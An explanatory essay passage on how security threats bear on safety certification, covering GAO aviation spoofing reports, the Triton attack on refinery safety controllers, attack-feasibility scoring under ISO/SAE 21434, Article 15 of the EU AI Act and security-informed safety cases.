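GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026) found that the FAA's current and proposed processes for certifying aircraft matched all the key security practices GAO had identified. It also noted that there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronic systems pilots use to fly and navigate.

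GAO's second report titled *Aviation Cybersecurity*, published on 21 September 2026, was much more critical. The FAA had identified spoofing, jamming and other threats to aviation's radio signals, but had not finished assessing the risks or deciding what to do about them. It also had no defined way of detecting all such threats in real time. The text messages that controllers, pilots and airlines exchange could be intercepted and forged. For example, someone could send a false message cancelling a flight's clearance. GAO made nine recommendations, and the Department of Transportation accepted all of them on the FAA's behalf.

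The two reports are compatible because they examined different things. In July, GAO assessed how the FAA checks that nobody can tamper with an aircraft's electronics. In September, it looked at the signals those electronics receive, which can be false even without tampering. The statement that no cyberattack on avionics has succeeded relies on the same distinction, because spoofing has corrupted the navigation of thousands of airliners. The July report itself mentions false GPS data as a possible result of security incidents.

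Without monitoring, the FAA can investigate interference only after someone reports it, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a summary from November 2026. Officials blamed budget limits. The summary describes a 2022 spoofing incident near Dallas that delayed more than 230 departures. GAO calls this an attack but does not say who was responsible or why. The FAA would need better monitoring even if every case were an accident, because controllers would face the same false positions.

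### Safety integrity level 3

Refineries and chemical plants often have a safety controller, a computer separate from the one that runs the process. It shuts the plant down when it detects dangerous conditions, such as high pressure. IEC 61508, the general standard for such equipment, grades it by safety integrity level. At level 3, the average probability of failing when needed is between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

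Suppose that a controller develops a hidden dangerous fault at a rate λ of 10⁻⁷ per hour and that technicians test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Call that interval T. The chance of a fault during the year is about λT. A fault is equally likely to appear at any time, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore

λT/2 = 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻⁴,

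which is within level 3. If dangerous pressure arises once in ten years, the pressure and a failed controller should coincide once in about 23,000 years.

IEC 61508 addresses design mistakes by requiring careful working methods, and it includes malicious actions in hazard analysis. But the rate λ covers only random hardware failures, so it does not account for someone rewriting the controller's program. If an attacker removed the shutdown function this way, the probability of failure on demand would rise to 1, and the expected time to an accident would fall from 23,000 years to ten, even though every component still worked. An attacker who could also raise the pressure could cause an accident without waiting for it to rise on its own.

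### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers tried to reprogram Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers at a refinery and petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Each controller has three processors that vote, and inspectors had certified the product for uses up to level 3. FireEye, the security company that investigated, named the malware Triton and published its findings that December.

The attackers seem to have triggered the shutdown by mistake. According to FireEye, a check found that the program on the redundant processors didn't match, so the controllers shut the process down, as they should after an internal error. Nobody was hurt. In March 2022 the US Justice Department made public an indictment of an employee of a Russian government research institute. It alleges that the attackers designed the software to stop the safety system from working, but instead caused two emergency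 shutdowns.

The first shutdown came in June and the second in August. According to Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to the attack, engineers treated the June shutdown as an equipment problem. This was reasonable, since their experience was with equipment problems, but it gave the attackers two more months. Under EASA's guidance, aircraft designers should now consider whether someone caused an incident on purpose whenever an operator reports one.

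The attack does not contradict the certified failure rate, because the hardware did not fail. The engineering behind the certificate even helped, because a controller that shuts down safely after an error also does so when an attacker causes the error. But this was partly luck, since a better attack program might have loaded without a mismatch, and the three processors would then have voted unanimously for the wrong action. Protection against attack also depended on customers keeping a physical key in the position that blocks reprogramming, a habit the failure rate does not measure. Schneider had told them to do this, but at this plant someone had left the key in the other position.

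If *a* is the yearly probability that someone defeats the controller and causes an accident, the total accident rate in the earlier example is roughly 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ + *a*. The owner can treat the certified figure as most of the danger only if they can believe that such an attack would succeed less than once in 23,000 years. That might be true of an average plant. For example, if we suppose one attack succeeded among 10,000 plants in ten years, the rate would be one in 100,000 plant-years. But the average is a poor estimate for a plant that someone has already chosen to attack, and the people who chose the one in Saudi Arabia had evidently worked on it for a long time.

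IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for process plants, has required a security risk assessment of safety systems since 2016. The IEC 62443 standards define security levels by the attacker's skill, resources and motivation. Both safety and security levels go up to 4, but a controller certified to safety level 3 may have no security level.

### How standards rate an attack

Since few organisations can estimate how often an attack will occur, security standards usually rate how hard it would be to carry out. One method in ISO/SAE 21434 assigns points for the time, expertise, product knowledge, opportunity for access and equipment an attacker needs. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

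The table scores an imaginary attack twice, first when one team has just discovered it and again after somebody has published a working tool.

| Factor | At discovery | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
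| Total | 31 (very low feasibility) | 5 (high feasibility) |

An attack feasibility rating can become wrong within hours even if the car has not changed, so it should carry a date and a list of the facts it depends on. By contrast, a broken part stays broken until someone replaces it, and a metal part wears at a rate engineers can measure.

Ratings can also become outdated even if nothing new is published. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. If AI cut the time needed for the imaginary attack from six months to one and changed nothing else, the attack's score would fall from 31 to 18 and its feasibility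 would rise from very low to medium.

The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Speed and expense affect the score directly, but the table has no row for persistence. The method rates how hard it is to succeed once, so two attacks with equal scores look equally dangerous even if a script can try one ten thousand times. The agency also said that the attacks were not new in kind and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. Its warning concerned cyberattacks in general, so it is a reason to check old ratings for cars and aircraft, but not evidence that all of them are wrong.

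UN Regulation 155 requires car manufacturers to keep monitoring new threats after they have rated and sold a car, and to report to the authorities at least once a year. EASA likewise expects aircraft designers to assess threats they did not foresee at certification. These duties probably matter more than the precision of the original rating.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers both accidents and attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. One paragraph deals with errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems, and suggests redundancy as a remedy. The next requires resilience against outsiders who try to change how a system behaves. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

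The article's wording is unusually direct, and it clearly covers a sticker that fools a camera, even though nobody has broken into a computer. But it sets no number for resilience, and the word "appropriate" leaves much to technical standards and the provider's judgement. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and security against which the provider tested the system. If the standards ask for that detail, a buyer could learn from the instructions whether the testers used a fixed list of attacks or adapted their attacks to the system.

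Article 15 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council then backed 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. On either timetable, the article does not yet apply to AI in regulated products.

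Even then, it will not apply directly to cars or civil aircraft. These remain under their own safety laws, though the Act requires the Commission to take Article 15 into account when writing new rules under those laws. The clearest legal duty to consider adversarial examples therefore does not directly cover the vehicles on which researchers have most often tried them. A separate article covers general-purpose language models and requires developers of the most capable ones to carry out and document adversarial testing.

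### Security-informed safety cases

In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) proposed joining the safety and security traditions inside the safety case. A safety case normally consists of claims, arguments that connect them, and supporting evidence, and they examined how an attacker could affect each part. Their reasoning, summarized in the subtitle *If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe*, is that a system isn't safe in the field if someone there can easily make it unsafe.

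The existing claims have to change, so adding a cybersecurity chapter at the end would not be enough. The table applies the approach to terrain warnings and plant controllers.

| Original claim | Revised claim | Added evidence | Reopen the case when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position data are accurate | The data are accurate, or the system detects that they are false, against a stated attacker | Tests in which the testers adapt their false signals | Someone demonstrates a new kind of false signal, or the airline starts flying near known spoofing |
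| Two channels fail independently | No single signal, supplier or login can defeat both | A record of everything the channels share | A modification gives them a common data source |
| The controller runs the program that engineers tested | Nobody can change the program unnoticed | Checks on suppliers, access and the installed code | Someone finds a flaw in the update process, or an unexplained shutdown occurs |

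Mathematical certificates can serve as evidence in such a case only alongside a claim that something keeps the attacker's changes within the certified radius.

An ordinary safety case needs review when the design or its use changes, but a security-informed case can also fail when an outsider publishes a new way to attack the system. Bloomfield and colleagues pointed out that protections weaken as attackers' abilities and technology improve, which may shorten the equipment's useful life. A refinery that expects to keep a controller for 25 years would have to plan to replace the controller's protections several times.

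Security measures can also make a system less safe. A password that keeps intruders out of a control panel may also delay an operator in an emergency. An urgent security update changes software that engineers have already checked, so they must either recheck it while the flaw stays open or install it with less checking than usual. Separate safety and security teams tend to find these conflicts late. In a joint safety and security case, both effects appear under the same claim, and someone has to decide between them.

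The approach has since spread into formal guidance. In 2018 the British Standards Institution published PAS 11281, a code of practice on how security affects safety in connected vehicles. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) asks anyone writing an assurance case to search for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and to record how they resolved each one. People who attack systems professionally are good at supplying defeaters. The record also lets a reviewer see which doubts were considered, whereas a case that contains only supporting evidence can look equally complete whether or not anyone looked for problems.

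### Whether anyone can estimate the likelihood of attack

Safety engineers have a serious objection to this. Their discipline relies on rates, and attacks don't occur at stable rates, as GPS spoofing shows. Any figure for the yearly probability of an attack on one refinery would be a guess, and combining it with a carefully measured failure rate could make the result look more reliable than it is.

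The objection is right about the number, but a safety case doesn't need it. Engineers can instead make a conditional claim, such as that an attacker with a given skill, budget and access could not disable the shutdown function within a month. Testers can check that claim. Someone must still choose which attacker to assume, and a company might choose a weak one to make the claim easier to meet, but the choice would at least be documented, so an inspector could dispute it.

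Engineers can also reverse the calculation, as with the controller above. Without estimating how often an attack would succeed, they can work out that the safety figure describes most of the risk only if successful attacks happen less than once in 23,000 years. If nobody is willing to defend a rate that low, the figure is incomplete. Some attacks are also common enough to count. An airline that flies past Cyprus every day can conclude that its aircraft will meet false signals without knowing why anyone sends them.

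Leaving out the attack term amounts to estimating it at zero. That may be close enough for a system that nobody could profit from attacking, but it is hard to defend for a refinery after the Triton attack.

### Whether worst cases would block useful systems

The other common objection is that no car, aircraft or chatbot could pass if regulators insisted on safety against every possible attacker. By Waymo's comparison, its cars have had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Keeping the cars off the road would have reduced injury crashes overall only if an attack had caused more than that number. A regulator who refused to license the cars until nobody could trick them would be protecting people from a small danger while leaving them exposed to the larger danger of human driving.

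None of these standards demands perfect security, so this argument is weaker against them than it would be against a rule that did. EASA asks that the remaining risk be acceptable, and recognises that what is acceptable depends on the product. For example, it says a threat with a potentially major effect on safety might be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter. Regulators can also limit where and when a system is used. An airline can keep flying an aircraft with a vulnerable terrain warning system if it avoids certain airports at night.

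The comparison of averages is less reassuring when thousands of cars run the same software, because one flaw can affect them all at once, whereas drunk drivers crash one at a time. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. They had warned the company, and nobody was hurt. An attacker with the same access could have harmed many people in one day, and years of good crash statistics would not have shown that this was possible. Regulators can require manufacturers to limit the size of such an attack without requiring them to make it impossible. For example, manufacturers could have to install updates on a few hundred cars first and isolate the brakes from anything connected to the internet.
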